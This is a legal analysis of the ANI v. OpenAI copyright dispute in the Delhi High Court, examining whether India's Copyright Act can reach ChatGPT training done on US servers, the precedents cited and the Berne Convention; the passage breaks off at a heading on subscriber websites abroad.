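# OpenAI's challenge to the jurisdiction finding in ANI v. OpenAI

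## What is the dispute between ANI and OpenAI, and where does it stand?

*ANI v. OpenAI* is a copyright suit in the Delhi High Court over the use of news articles to build and run ChatGPT. Asian News International (ANI), an Indian news agency, filed it in 2024 against OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot. ANI also asked for an interim injunction, which would restrain OpenAI until the court decides the suit. Justice Amit Bansal refused the injunction on 24 July 2026, holding provisionally that India's Copyright Act 1957 permits OpenAI to store ANI's articles for training. ANI appealed in September.

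On 21 November OpenAI filed its own challenge, although it had won. It wants the court to overturn one finding in Justice Bansal's July refusal, that Indian copyright law can apply to training OpenAI carries out on servers in the United States. The finding did not change the result, because the judge went on to treat the training as lawful under Indian law.

The source for this November filing is Reuters' *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). Reuters reports that it holds a 26% interest in ANI, and has said it is not involved in the agency's business practices or operations. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment and has given no public reason for the challenge, so every account of its motive is an inference from the record.

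### The parties and their two claims

ANI has its registered office and principal place of business in Delhi. It publishes articles and interviews free on its website and licenses its material to subscribers, including leading news publications. Srivastava reports in *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT* that ANI was the first Indian media house to sue OpenAI. India is one of OpenAI's biggest markets by number of ChatGPT users, and OpenAI accepts that it offers its services to people across the country, including in Delhi.

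In the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OPCO LLC* (2026), Justice Bansal begins by setting out ANI's two infringement claims. The training claim is that OpenAI infringed by copying and storing ANI's articles to train its models. The output claim is that ChatGPT's answers reproduce ANI's articles.

ANI supported the output claim with nine examples. In one, it asked ChatGPT what the mother of Neeraj Chopra, who won silver in the javelin at the 2024 Olympics, had told the media about the Pakistani gold medallist. She had given the interview in Hindi, and ANI contends that ChatGPT returned an exact or nearly exact copy of ANI's English translation. OpenAI answers that copyright protects the wording of news but not the facts, that none of the responses is substantially similar to an ANI article, and that ANI went to extreme lengths with its prompts to get even those responses.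 At the first hearing, ANI also complained that ChatGPT had falsely credited political news to it, as Outlook Business reported in *Delhi HC Summons OpenAI in Copyright Case, Appoints Amicus Curiae for Guidance*. None of the issues the court later framed deals with that complaint.

### How ChatGPT uses an article

ChatGPT runs on large language models, systems that predict the next word from the words before it. To train one, a developer first gathers hundreds of billions of words of text. Much of it comes from scraping, in which programs called crawlers automatically visit web pages and copy what they find. Some of it is licensed. The developer stores this text, filters it for quality and safety, and splits it into small pieces called tokens, each with an identifying number. A further step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

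The developer then trains the model by giving it passages with words missing. The model predicts the missing words, and software compares its predictions with the original text. The model's settings change slightly after each comparison, and its predictions improve over a vast number of repetitions. Later training on sample instructions and good responses makes the model better at answering questions.

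The parties disagree about what the models retain of an article after training. ANI contends that they memorise text and can reproduce it. OpenAI contends that they neither store the training text nor access it once training ends, and it calls verbatim repetition a rare glitch. OpenAI's storage of the articles during training is a separate issue. Section 14 of the Copyright Act gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, which includes "the storing of it in any medium by electronic means", so a copy on a server can infringe even if no reader ever sees it.

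That makes the location of each step important. On ANI's account, the process starts in India, where OpenAI's crawler takes articles from ANI's website. OpenAI then stores and processes the text and trains its models on it in the United States. The finished model sends its answers back to users in India. The output claim therefore concerns conduct in Delhi, while most of the conduct behind the training claim happens in the United States.

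In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches outside material, for instance from a website, when a user asks a question. It bases its answer on that material as well as on its training, so it can draw on an article that was never in the training data.

This difference undermined much of ANI's evidence. The articles that Justice Bansal listed from ANI's examples were published between 9 August and 30 September 2024. ANI did not dispute that training had ended in April 2022 for GPT-4 and in April 2024 for GPT-4o, the two models in question, so neither could have memorised those articles. Justice Bansal inferred that ChatGPT had drawn on ANI's website live, perhaps through RAG. But ANI had mentioned RAG only in argument, not in its plaint, the document that sets out a plaintiff's case.

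### The four issues

When the suit first came before him, on 19 November 2024, Justice Bansal framed four issues:

1. Does OpenAI infringe ANI's copyright by storing its material to train ChatGPT?
2. Does OpenAI infringe ANI's copyright by using its material to generate answers for users?
3. Does OpenAI's use qualify as "fair use" under section 52 of the Act?
4. Do Indian courts have jurisdiction over the suit, given that OpenAI's servers are in the United States?

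Justice Bansal later corrected "fair use", the American term, to "fair dealing", the term in the Indian Act. Section 52 of the Act lists uses of a work that do not infringe copyright. The relevant use here is "private or personal use, including research".

In his ruling, Justice Bansal separated the fourth issue into two questions. The first is forum jurisdiction, or whether the Delhi High Court may hear the suit. The second is the reach of the Act, or whether the Copyright Act applies to conduct that ends on servers abroad. A court can have power over a defendant and still find that the statute does not cover what the defendant did. The jurisdiction finding is paragraph 55 of the judgment, where the judge answered both questions in ANI's favour. OpenAI's November filing, as Reuters describes it, concerns the reach of the Act.

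### What the July ruling decided

ANI asked for an interim injunction, a temporary court order, to stop OpenAI from storing, publishing, reproducing or otherwise using its copyrighted content. Courts can grant such orders because a suit like this one can take years to reach a verdict, and the plaintiff may suffer harm in the meantime that money cannot repair. To get the injunction, ANI had to show a prima facie case, meaning one that looks sound on the papers before anyone has tested the evidence at trial. The court also weighs which side would suffer more from a wrong decision (the balance of convenience) and whether the harm would be irreparable.

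Justice Bansal reached these results:

- The Delhi High Court may hear the suit, and applying the Act to the training claim would not, on a first view, extend Indian law beyond India.
- ANI owns the copyright in the original articles on its website, at least for the purposes of the application, though OpenAI may contest individual articles at trial.
- ANI did not make out a prima facie case that ChatGPT's answers infringe, as Fox Mandal's *Delhi High Court Holds AI Training to Be Prima Facie Fair Dealing* explains, because an answer must be substantially similar to the article and not merely draw on it.
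- OpenAI's temporary storage of the articles during training does engage ANI's right of reproduction, a point that Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* brings out.
- That storage is nonetheless fair dealing, as "private or personal use, including research", and so does not infringe.
- An injunction would do irreparable injury to OpenAI and to the public interest.

Justice Bansal's findings are all provisional, including the jurisdiction finding that OpenAI now contests and the one that spared it an injunction. He recorded that his observations served only to decide the application and would have no bearing on the final outcome. The suit continues, and he left for trial the disputed question of whether OpenAI keeps its training data permanently so that its models can memorise and repeat ANI's work.

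### From the first hearing to the appeal

In the Delhi High Court, a single judge hears a suit first, and appeals go to a Division Bench of two other judges of the same court. Justice Bansal heard this suit and ruled for OpenAI, which is now asking a Division Bench to undo part of the ruling.

- **19 November 2024.** Justice Bansal summons OpenAI and frames the four issues. He also appoints two amici curiae, independent advisers to the court: the advocate Adarsh Ramanujan and the law professor Arul George Scaria. They would later disagree about whether the Act reaches OpenAI's training.
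- **4 July 2025.** The court lets six outside organisations intervene, on the legal issues only. The Federation of Indian Publishers, the Digital News Publishers Association and the Indian Music Industry broadly support ANI. Flux Labs AI, a start-up, and two think tanks, IGAP Project and the Broadband India Forum, broadly support OpenAI.
- **27 March 2026.** Justice Bansal reserves judgment, after hearing submissions on 21 days since February 2025.
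- **24 July 2026.** He refuses the injunction in a judgment of 135 pages.
- **27 July 2026.** The Delhi High Court corrects a case name in paragraph 80. Justice Bansal had quoted an American ruling on how little of the plaintiffs' books Meta's Llama models would reproduce, and had attributed it to *Bartz v. Anthropic* instead of *Kadrey v. Meta*. The correction leaves the results as they were.
- **8 September 2026.** ANI takes its appeal to the High Court, as Thapliyal reported in *ANI Moves Delhi High Court Against Rejection Of Interim Relief* (2026).
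- **15 September 2026.** Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora, sitting as the Division Bench, issue notice, which calls on OpenAI to respond. They decline to restrain OpenAI before hearing its side, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC declines to immediately restrain OpenAI from scraping ANI content* (2026).
- **21 November 2026.** OpenAI files its challenge to the jurisdiction finding.
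- **5 December 2026.** The court has listed the appeal for hearing on this date.

The court has not granted ANI an injunction. *ANI Media Pvt Ltd V. OpenAI OPCO LLC* (2025), a case tracker by the law firm CMS, records that early in the case the court saw no evident immediate harm because OpenAI had excluded ANI's content from its web crawlers. This could prevent new collection from ANI's site but could not reverse any training OpenAI had already done.

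ANI has appealed the fair dealing finding, arguing that Justice Bansal stretched an exception for private use and research to cover large-scale commercial exploitation. The Division Bench therefore has a challenge to the July ruling from each side. As of 5 December 2026, no report had appeared of what happened at that day's hearing, which judges sat, or when the case will next be heard.

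## What did the court decide about training done on US servers?

OpenAI wanted the court to decide jurisdiction before hearing arguments about infringement, and contended that only the courts of California could hear the dispute. The New Publishing Standard reported that Justice Bansal refused to hear jurisdiction separately from the merits, and scheduled both to be heard from 21 February 2025. In the July judgment he addressed jurisdiction first, because he could not decide the other three issues without it. Paragraphs 36 to 42 of the Delhi High Court judgment record the arguments of the parties, the intervenors and the two amici. His analysis, in paragraphs 43 to 55, fills fewer than four pages, much of which is long quotations from two earlier cases.

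The judge's finding on forum jurisdiction rests on a clear statutory rule and facts that OpenAI admits. His finding on the reach of the Copyright Act has much weaker support. It relies on a description of how training works, two precedents about other problems, and a link to the output claim, which he later rejected.

Where publishers can sue and how far the Copyright Act reaches are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026) describes the worldwide dispute as one about forum: whether publishers can sue where people use chatbots or only where companies build the models. The same article reports that OpenAI wants a ruling on the reach of the Act. The law firm AZB & Partners (2026) treats the two questions separately in its analysis.

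### May the Delhi High Court hear the suit?

In an ordinary Indian civil suit, section 20 of the Code of Civil Procedure 1908 requires the plaintiff to sue where the defendant lives or carries on business, or where the cause of action (the facts that give the plaintiff a right to sue) arose, even in part. Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act also allows a copyright owner to sue where the owner lives or carries on business, whatever the Code provides.

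ANI met the section 62(2) test because OpenAI admits that ANI is based in Delhi. OpenAI also admits serving users there. Justice Bansal added that ChatGPT had produced the disputed responses within the court's area, in answer to ANI's own prompts. On these facts, he provisionally held that the court had jurisdiction under both provisions.

His reasoning on section 20 is thin, and he did not say which of its clauses he was applying. AZB & Partners take him to mean that a substantial part of the cause of action arose in Delhi. SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), a commentary from an Indian intellectual property blog, objects that this would base jurisdiction on where a defendant markets its chatbot and where a plaintiff prompts it. A plaintiff could then choose the court of almost any city by typing a prompt there. That is a fair worry about future cases, but it helps OpenAI little in this one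 because ANI's Delhi office satisfies section 62(2) anyway.

OpenAI also argued that ANI had joined two separate causes of action and had to establish jurisdiction for each, so a connection between Delhi and ChatGPT's answers could not give the court jurisdiction over the training claim. Justice Bansal did not answer this argument directly in this part of the judgment. A Division Bench of the Delhi High Court had already addressed a very similar argument in *Blueberry Books & Ors. vs Google India Pvt. Ltd & Ors* (2016). Amazon, one of the defendants, offered services in Delhi but argued that the alleged infringement had happened only in the United States. The judges replied that carrying on business in the court's area is enough under section 20, even if the defendant does not carry on there the particular activity that the plaintiff is suing over. OpenAI admits serving users in Delhi, so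 it is in much the same position as Amazon was. ANI's case on forum is therefore stronger than Justice Bansal's paragraphs suggest, even for the training claim.

The parties, the intervenors and Professor Scaria cited several other precedents, including these three:

- *Exphar SA v. Eupharma Laboratories*, a Supreme Court decision of 2004. The Federation of Indian Publishers used it to argue that Parliament meant section 62 as an extra ground of jurisdiction, on top of section 20. Professor Scaria relied on it too, and OpenAI called that reliance misplaced.
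- *Indian Performing Rights Society v. Sanjay Dalia*, a Supreme Court decision of 2015. The Digital News Publishers Association cited it alongside section 62, arguing that at least part of the cause of action arose in Delhi. The Supreme Court confirmed in that case that an owner may sue at its own place of business even if nothing relevant happened there. It also set a limit: an owner whose head office is in the place where the cause of action arose cannot go to a distant branch office and sue there instead. The limit does not trouble ANI, which sued at its head office.
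- *Banyan Tree Holding v. A. Murali Krishna Reddy*, a 2009 decision by a Division Bench of the Delhi High Court. It supplies the "purposeful availment" test, which asks whether an online business has deliberately sought customers in the court's area. The Digital News Publishers Association and the Indian Music Industry said that OpenAI had done so by selling subscriptions in Delhi. OpenAI answered that the test cannot confer jurisdiction over a cause of action that arises outside India.

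Justice Bansal cited none of the three authorities in his own analysis, but he did rely on OpenAI's targeting of Indian users, which is the kind of fact *Banyan Tree* makes relevant. As used here, all three concern where a plaintiff may sue and do not settle whether the Copyright Act covers a copy on an American server.

OpenAI also cited ChatGPT's terms of use, under which users agree to the jurisdiction of San Francisco's courts. It raised them only against the output claim. ANI had used ChatGPT to obtain its examples, so OpenAI could say that ANI had accepted the terms. It had no similar agreement covering the training. ANI replied that infringement does not depend on any contract between OpenAI and its users, and that a contract cannot waive the remedies in section 62. Justice Bansal evidently did not accept OpenAI's argument, since he went on to consider the output claim, but he gave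 no reason and his analysis does not mention the terms.

### Does the Copyright Act cover the training?

OpenAI argued that it cannot have infringed copyright in India because it stores the data and trains its models elsewhere, according to Bar and Bench's *ChatGPT data not stored in India, Copyright Act does not apply*. Its senior counsel, Amit Sibal, relied on section 62 of the Copyright Act together with section 1(2), which sets the Act's territorial extent. He also told the court that the location of the training was undisputed. According to the judgment, ANI replied that the location of the servers made no difference.

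The two amici agreed that the Delhi High Court could hear the suit, but they disagreed about whether the Act covers OpenAI's training. Scaria sided with OpenAI, arguing that the whole training process happens outside India and does not fall under the Indian Act merely because OpenAI accesses data from India. He pointed to *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, in which the claimant did not press its training claim in the United Kingdom because the training took place elsewhere. A summary on Mondaq attributes this point to OpenAI, but the judgment lists it among Scaria's submissions. Adarsh Ramanujan disagreed with Scaria and asked the court to consider training as a whole, including how OpenAI accesses data in India and transmits it out of the country before storing it.

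Justice Bansal adopted Ramanujan's approach. His reasoning, in paragraphs 51 to 54, runs as follows:

1. The Copyright Act has no force outside India. He said there could be "no doubt" about this, so OpenAI won its starting point.
2. Storing ANI's articles on US servers is "a terminal step in the chain of events". The chain begins with access to the articles from India and their transmission abroad.
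3. The Act does not require a court to cut that chain and look only at the last link.
4. If a court did cut it, infringers could evade Indian law by moving the last link to servers abroad.
5. A Delhi judge had already held, in a case about the messaging service Telegram, that foreign servers do not deprive Indian copyright owners of their remedies in Indian courts.
6. The training claim cannot be entirely divorced from the output claim, because the output claim depends on the training and the output appears in Delhi.

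He did not discuss *Getty Images* or explain why he disagreed with Scaria.

The chain must start in India, and SpicyIP questions whether it does, because OpenAI accessed the articles online, which is not obviously the same as accessing them "from India". Paragraphs 43 to 55 of the judgment contain no finding about where ANI's website keeps its data or how OpenAI obtained the articles. Earlier in the judgment, Justice Bansal noted that developers usually take web text from large collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. ANI's subscribers also publish its material on their own sites. If OpenAI took some of the articles from an archive or a subscriber's site held outside India, ANI would find it harder to show that the chain started in India. The court has not yet tried this question of evidence.

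Even if ANI proves that the chain starts in India, the legal effect is unclear, as SpicyIP also notes. Justice Bansal may have meant only that foreign servers do not, on their own, defeat ANI's claim, so ANI could go to trial and try to prove that something OpenAI did in India was an infringement. Or he may have gone much further and meant that the American copies themselves come under Indian law, because they complete a process that began in India. He did not identify a right in section 14 that the access or the transmission would infringe, and whether either can infringe is a separate question.

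The rest of the judgment suggests that Justice Bansal took the bigger step of treating the whole chain, including its American end, as happening at least partly in India. He accepted that the Indian Act has no force outside India, but then applied it to storage that OpenAI itself says takes place in the United States, and excused that storage as fair dealing. The only way to reconcile these positions is to treat the whole chain as partly Indian.

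His practical concern about evasion is reasonable up to a point. It would apply to a company that copied Indian works in Delhi and then moved its servers to Singapore to escape a lawsuit. But OpenAI is an American company that trains its models in its own country, and nothing in these paragraphs suggests that it put its servers there to avoid Indian law. Even if motive is irrelevant and the owner's loss is the same either way, an argument about evasion assumes that Indian law applied to the copying, which was the point in dispute.

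### *Blueberry Books v. Google India*

Justice Bansal opened this part of his analysis with *Blueberry Books*, which he presented as a case OpenAI relied on. That seems inconsistent with his own record of the arguments. According to paragraph 36.4, OpenAI said reliance on the case was misplaced, and according to paragraph 42.3, it was Scaria who cited it. The case had gone against Amazon, the American defendant, so it would have been an odd authority for OpenAI to choose.

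Blueberry Books, a Delhi publisher, produced a series of children's books called *Moral Stories*. In 2012 it found four of its stories in a phone app, "Story Time for Kids", and sued the app's maker and several companies whose platforms offered it. The single judge removed Amazon and the Indian subsidiaries of Google and the company behind BlackBerry from the suit, and the appeal was about whether to put them back. Amazon had said that only customers in the United States could download the app from its store. It admitted to 33 downloads, worth about $25 in total, but said they all took place there.

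The Division Bench restored all three. It wrote, "That the Copyright Act applies territorially is undeniable," but decided that this alone did not prevent the court from hearing the case. Even assuming that Amazon was right and no infringement had occurred in India, the court could hear the suit because Blueberry was based in Delhi and Amazon did business there. The judges added that Amazon might have good defences on the merits.

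Justice Bansal quoted a later passage of the judgment, which he numbers as paragraph 27 but which is paragraph 20 in the published text. In it, the judges refused to accept at that stage Amazon's argument that the Act does not apply to infringements in the United States. The argument depended on Amazon's "unilateral assertion" about download restrictions and the number of downloads, which the plaintiff contested. Accepting that assertion would have denied the plaintiff a trial.

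Justice Bansal wrote, accurately, that the Division Bench "did not uphold" Amazon's contention, but the Division Bench did not reject it either. It left the contention for trial because Amazon and Blueberry disagreed about facts. That reason does not carry over well to ANI's case. The submissions in paragraphs 36 to 42 include no claim that OpenAI trains its models in India, so OpenAI and ANI mainly disagree about how the law applies to an agreed fact.

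*Blueberry Books* gives ANI good authority on forum. If the parties later dispute where OpenAI obtained the articles, the case also supports leaving that dispute to trial rather than accepting OpenAI's written account. It does not support the idea that copying in the United States can infringe an Indian copyright because the material came from India.

### *Neetu Singh v. Telegram*

Step 5 in Justice Bansal's reasoning comes from the Delhi High Court's 2022 decision in *Neetu Singh & Anr. versus Telegram FZ LLC & Ors*. Neetu Singh writes textbooks for competitive examinations and founded a company that runs coaching centres. People shared her books and recorded lectures on Telegram channels without permission, sometimes for money. The court ordered Telegram to take channels down, but the channels' operators opened new ones under almost the same names, such as "spoken1213" in place of "spoken1212".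 Singh could not sue the operators for damages because she did not know who they were, so she asked the court to make Telegram identify them.

Telegram did not contest her copyright for the purposes of that application. It objected that the operators' data was on servers in Singapore and that Singapore's privacy law barred it from disclosing the data. Justice Prathiba Singh ordered Telegram to disclose the phone numbers, IP addresses and email addresses behind the channels. In the passage that Justice Bansal quoted, she said Telegram could not leave copyright owners without a remedy "against the actual infringers" by choosing to keep its servers abroad. She added that, with cloud computing, "conventional concepts of territoriality cannot be strictly applied".

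Justice Bansal called this reasoning "fully applicable" to OpenAI. The earlier judge's last remark is broad enough to help ANI, but she was deciding a case with different facts. She gave three reasons for jurisdiction: the plaintiffs were in Delhi, the copied works were circulating in Delhi, and the people sharing them were probably in India too, since the material was for Indian examinations. The infringement was therefore happening in India, while the information about who was responsible was in Singapore. In ANI's training claim, the alleged infringement itself occurs on the foreign server.

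OpenAI made this objection at the hearing, and SpicyIP makes a similar one. The blog points out that *Neetu Singh* concerned whether an Indian court could enforce a procedural order against an intermediary, and did not decide whether Indian courts have jurisdiction over infringement committed abroad. In that judgment, Justice Singh wrote that disclosure was not a comment on Telegram's liability.

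The worry about owners left with no remedy also applies less to ANI, which knows whom it is suing, whereas Singh could not sue anonymous channel operators anywhere until she had their names. One point in *Neetu Singh* even favours OpenAI. Justice Singh noted that Singapore protects Indian works too under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The United States also belongs to the convention, so if the Indian Act did not cover OpenAI's training, ANI would still have copyright in the United States. It would have to sue there under American law, however, with the cost and uncertainty that involves.

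Comparing the uploads in the two cases helps ANI more, but only to a point. Justice Singh thought it relevant that the channel operators had probably uploaded their data from India, and the transmission of ANI's articles from India to American servers is somewhat similar. But the channel operators were the alleged infringers, acting in India, and they were sending copies back to users in India. ANI lawfully put its articles on its own website, and OpenAI copied them later.

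The Division Bench now hearing the appeals does not have to follow *Neetu Singh*, because a single judge decided it. *Blueberry Books* has more authority because a Division Bench decided it, but it supports the reach of the Act less strongly.

### The link to ChatGPT's answers

Justice Bansal seems to have noticed the difference between Telegram's case and OpenAI's. Right after calling the earlier reasoning fully applicable, he observed that in *Neetu Singh* the data had been circulating within the court's area even though the servers were abroad. For ANI's case to match, something had to be circulating in Delhi, and in the next paragraph he tied the training claim to ChatGPT's answers. He wrote that the output claim was "based on training of the LLM" and that the output appeared in Delhi, so he was not inclined to separate the two claims.

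Justice Bansal kept the training and output claims together on the ground that output depends on training, but the rest of the judgment badly weakens that reasoning. As SpicyIP sets out, he found about thirty paragraphs later that ChatGPT had reached the articles in ANI's examples through web search and could not have memorised them, so the answers in evidence did not come from training on those articles. Because the output claim also failed prima facie, his provisional findings left no infringing copy of ANI's work circulating in Delhi, whereas infringing copies were central to *Neetu Singh*.

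ANI can answer part of this because courts generally decide whether they can hear a suit based on what the plaintiff alleges, not on whether the allegations later succeed. The Division Bench in *Blueberry Books* took this approach when it refused to hold a "mini-trial" over Google India's role. ANI alleged that ChatGPT was reproducing its articles in Delhi, which was enough to bring the dispute before a Delhi court. The later failure of the output claim therefore does not affect forum jurisdiction.

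It does weaken the finding on the reach of the Act. If a statute does not cover copying in the United States, a plaintiff cannot bring that copying under it by alleging a different infringement in India, especially one for which it has no prima facie case. ANI's nine examples do not show that a model memorised its articles during training and was repeating them to users in Delhi. If ANI showed this at trial, the argument would be stronger, because the training and the answers would then be parts of one infringement.

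### What paragraph 55 says

In the single sentence that contains the jurisdiction finding, Justice Bansal wrote that, on a prima facie view, "it cannot be said at this stage" that the court lacks jurisdiction over the suit, or that the alleged infringement through training would involve applying the Act outside India. He was firmer about forum a few paragraphs earlier, where he wrote "I hold" that the court would have jurisdiction, and in paragraph 51, where he called OpenAI's argument on the reach of the Act "untenable", again on a prima facie view. But he did not expressly hold that the Act covers training on American servers.

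Read literally, paragraph 55 rejects OpenAI's objection only for now, which limits what ANI can claim to have won. It does not establish that OpenAI's American copies are subject to Indian law, and OpenAI can raise the objection again at trial, with evidence about where its crawlers, archives and servers were. Justice Bansal said that he could not call this an extraterritorial case at this stage, but he did not say that the Act extends beyond India.

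## Can Indian copyright law apply to copies made abroad?

The AI copyright expert Andres Guadamuz notes in TechnoLlama's *Llama in India* that the parties, the intervenors and the amici all accepted that OpenAI trains its models in the United States, and disagreed only about what follows from this. The Division Bench must therefore decide, as a question of law, whether the Copyright Act covers a copy that OpenAI makes in the United States of an article that ANI published in India.

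In its November filing, as Reuters reports, OpenAI makes two points: getting access to a work is not in itself an infringement, and India's statute does not govern what a company does on foreign servers. Combined with the wording of the Act, those points make a short argument:

1. A person infringes copyright only by doing something that the Act reserves to the copyright owner.
2. The Act reserves those things to the owner within India.
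3. Visiting a web page is not one of them.
4. Storing a copy is one of them, but OpenAI stores its copies in the United States.

If all four steps hold, the training claim fails under Indian law before the court reaches fair dealing.

In a statement to Reuters, ANI answered that the Act applies because the process begins when OpenAI takes material from an Indian website. ANI could build a stronger argument on this brief statement. OpenAI had to get ANI's pages from somewhere before it could store them in the United States. If it got them from India, the taking and the storing are arguably one act of reproduction that crosses a border, and the Act does not expressly require every part of an act to happen in India. ANI could use this argument against step 4, and perhaps step 2.

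OpenAI wrote that the training claim "admittedly" concerns acts "entirely outside the territory of India". ANI does not contest where the servers are, but it has publicly conceded nothing else.

### What the Act provides about place

The main provision on territory is section 1(2) of *The Copyright Act, 1957* (India Code, 1957), under which the Act "extends to the whole of India". Under section 13, copyright exists "throughout India" in original literary works. A published work generally qualifies if it was first published in India or its author was an Indian citizen.

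ANI's articles easily meet that test, but the test only determines which works Indian law protects. The law can protect an article without governing every copy of it worldwide.

Section 14 gives the owner of copyright in a literary work, such as a news article, the exclusive right to reproduce it (which includes storing it electronically), issue copies to the public, perform it in public, communicate it to the public, make a film or sound recording of it, translate it and adapt it. Under section 51(a), anyone who does one of these things without a licence infringes, unless an exception applies. Section 51(b) covers people who deal in infringing copies, for instance by selling them or importing them into India.

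ANI can point out that section 51(a) does not contain the words "in India". OpenAI can reply that the import rule, which makes it an infringement to bring foreign copies into the country, does contain them, and that this rule makes most sense if copying abroad is outside the Act. The reply is good but not conclusive, because the importer is often not the person who made the copies, so Parliament could have wanted a rule for importers in any case.

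In *Gramophone Company of India v. Birendra Bahadur Pandey* (1984), the Supreme Court held that "import" covered allegedly pirated cassettes even though they were only passing through Calcutta on their way from Singapore to Nepal. That reading is generous to copyright owners, but it still depended on the cassettes entering India. As far as the record shows, OpenAI's training data has stayed in the United States.

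Another provision, section 40A, gives OpenAI some help. It lets the government protect performances that took place outside India "as if they took place in India". Parliament therefore knew how to make the Act treat a foreign event as an Indian one, but it wrote nothing similar about copying in sections 14 or 51. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because section 40A concerns which performances and broadcasts get protection.

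Under these provisions, OpenAI has the better argument on step 2. If someone abroad copies an ANI article from a source that is also abroad, it is hard to see how the Indian Act applies. But none of these provisions addresses a person abroad who copies from a source in India.

### What the Berne Convention adds

Under the Berne Convention, to which India and the United States both belong, an author has a separate copyright under each country's law rather than a single worldwide one. Article 5(1) of *The Berne Convention* (1971) requires each member country to give authors from other member countries the rights it gives its own nationals. An ANI article therefore has Indian copyright in India and American copyright in the United States.

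Under Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, apart from the convention's own provisions, the extent of protection and the available remedies are "governed exclusively by the laws of the country where protection is claimed". ANI could argue that this means the country where the owner sues, which is India. OpenAI could argue that it means the country where the owner wants protection against copying, which is the United States for copies on American servers.

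OpenAI's reading of the convention fits better with a system of separate national copyrights, though the convention does not settle the appeal for either side. On ANI's reading, an owner could change the law that governs a copy just by suing in a different country. ANI would gain little even if the court accepted its reading, because the court would then apply the Copyright Act and still have to decide whether that Act covers copies made in the United States. Article 5(3) leads to the same result, since it leaves protection in a work's country of origin to that country's domestic law.

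### Which steps in training use an exclusive right, and where?

A crawler visits a web page by sending a request to the computer that hosts it. Section 14 gives the copyright owner no right to control who requests or reads a work. OpenAI is therefore correct that access alone does not infringe copyright. If it did, everyone who read ANI's free website would need a licence.

The host computer then sends the page back. Sending it involves some copying, since the host reads the page into its memory and machines along the route may briefly hold parts of it. Section 14 sets no minimum time for electronic storage, so ANI could call these momentary copies reproductions, and some of them may occur in India. This argument has two problems:

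- **ANI's own website makes the first copy.** ANI set up its site to send pages to anyone who asks. It would have to show that the copy in the host's memory was OpenAI's doing and that ANI had not permitted it.
- **The Act exempts brief copies made in transmission.** Section 52(1)(b) covers "transient or incidental" storage "purely in the technical process of electronic transmission". ANI could argue that the process was not "purely" technical because OpenAI wanted a lasting copy at the end. But the word more naturally describes the brief storage on the way than what the recipient does afterwards.

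The transmission is also unlikely to count as OpenAI communicating the article to the public. Section 2(ff) defines communication to the public as making a work available for the public to see or hear, but here ANI's website is sending the page to one company.

Next, OpenAI saves the text on its own servers. This is plainly a reproduction, and Justice Bansal found that it engaged ANI's right. The copying happens in the United States, unless OpenAI saved an earlier copy elsewhere.

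ANI's best argument is that this reproduction started in India. Suppose someone in Delhi puts a newspaper on a scanner connected to a printer in California. ANI could say that the copying happens in both places. OpenAI could point to section 14, which gives the owner the right to reproduce a work "in any material form". The only lasting material form here is the printed page, which is made in California. ANI could answer that infringement under section 51 depends on what a person "does", and that a person who operates the scanner and the printer together is doing one thing.

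OpenAI's version seems stronger. If it had requested ANI's pages and kept nothing, it would have infringed no right in India, and if it had copied the same text from a source in the United States, the Indian Act would not have applied. ANI needs a rule under which a lawful act in India and a copy made outside the Act's territory together infringe Indian copyright. Justice Bansal's "chain of events" would be such a rule, but he did not identify a provision of the Act that creates it. The scanner example also makes ANI's position look better than it is, because the person with the scanner acts in Delhi, whereas OpenAI may have sent its requests from another country.

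OpenAI makes further copies as it prepares the stored text for training. ANI might also call these copies adaptations, since section 2(a) defines adaptation to include a use of a work "involving its re-arrangement or alteration". But OpenAI makes all these copies in the United States, so they raise the same problem as the storage. Adjusting the model's settings is not itself one of the acts listed in section 14. It could matter only if the settings then contained a reproduction of the article, which OpenAI denies.

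The last step, use of the finished model, does reach India. If ChatGPT gives someone in Delhi a substantial part of an ANI article, ANI can allege infringement there without relying on any act in the United States. This is the output claim, and it failed on the evidence ANI had produced.

ANI may have another claim about ChatGPT's answers. In LiveLaw's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, Krishna Ravi Srinivas and Feba Sara Vinu of NALSAR University of Law point out that the court did not decide whether showing an article through live retrieval communicates it to the public. ANI had not properly pleaded the point. The right to communicate a work to the public does not depend on proof of copying, so ANI could raise it without showing where, or whether, OpenAI had stored the article. Guadamuz doubts that live retrieval is a communication to the public. If it is, ANI would win a claim about what ChatGPT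 shows users in India, but that would not settle the claim about training.

If OpenAI put a model containing memorised articles on servers in India, ANI could also try to use the import rule. It would have to prove the memorisation and persuade the court that a model's parameters can be an "infringing copy" of an article.

It is not clear that OpenAI reproduced any articles in India during the training process, unless one of its machines saved the text there. Whether that happened depends on how OpenAI collected each article.

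### One article, three routes

Suppose ANI published a report on a Delhi hospital in 2021, early enough for GPT-4's training data to include it. OpenAI could have obtained the report in several ways.

#### From ANI's own website

ANI describes this route, and Justice Bansal provisionally accepted something close to it later in his judgment. AZB & Partners report that, in the part on fair dealing, he found that OpenAI had obtained ANI's works from ANI's freely available website, without using unauthorised sources or bypassing paywalls.

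That finding identifies the website but not the country where its servers are. ANI is in Delhi, but it could host its site anywhere, and many large sites keep duplicate pages on servers around the world so that they load quickly. If a server in Singapore sent the hospital report to OpenAI in the United States, the text need not have passed through India. ANI could still say that OpenAI took it from an Indian website, but "Indian" would then describe the publisher, not where the text was sent from or received.

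The crawler's location matters more. OpenAI can run it on a rented machine in any country. If it ran on a machine in Mumbai that saved the hospital report and later sent it to the United States, OpenAI made a copy in India. ANI would not need the chain of events to bring that first copy under the Act, although OpenAI could still claim an exception. If the crawler ran in the United States, OpenAI made its first lasting copy there, even if ANI's server was in Delhi.

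OpenAI is the party most likely to have records of where its crawlers ran. ANI can show where it hosted its own pages, but that evidence is less useful.

#### From a subscriber's website abroad

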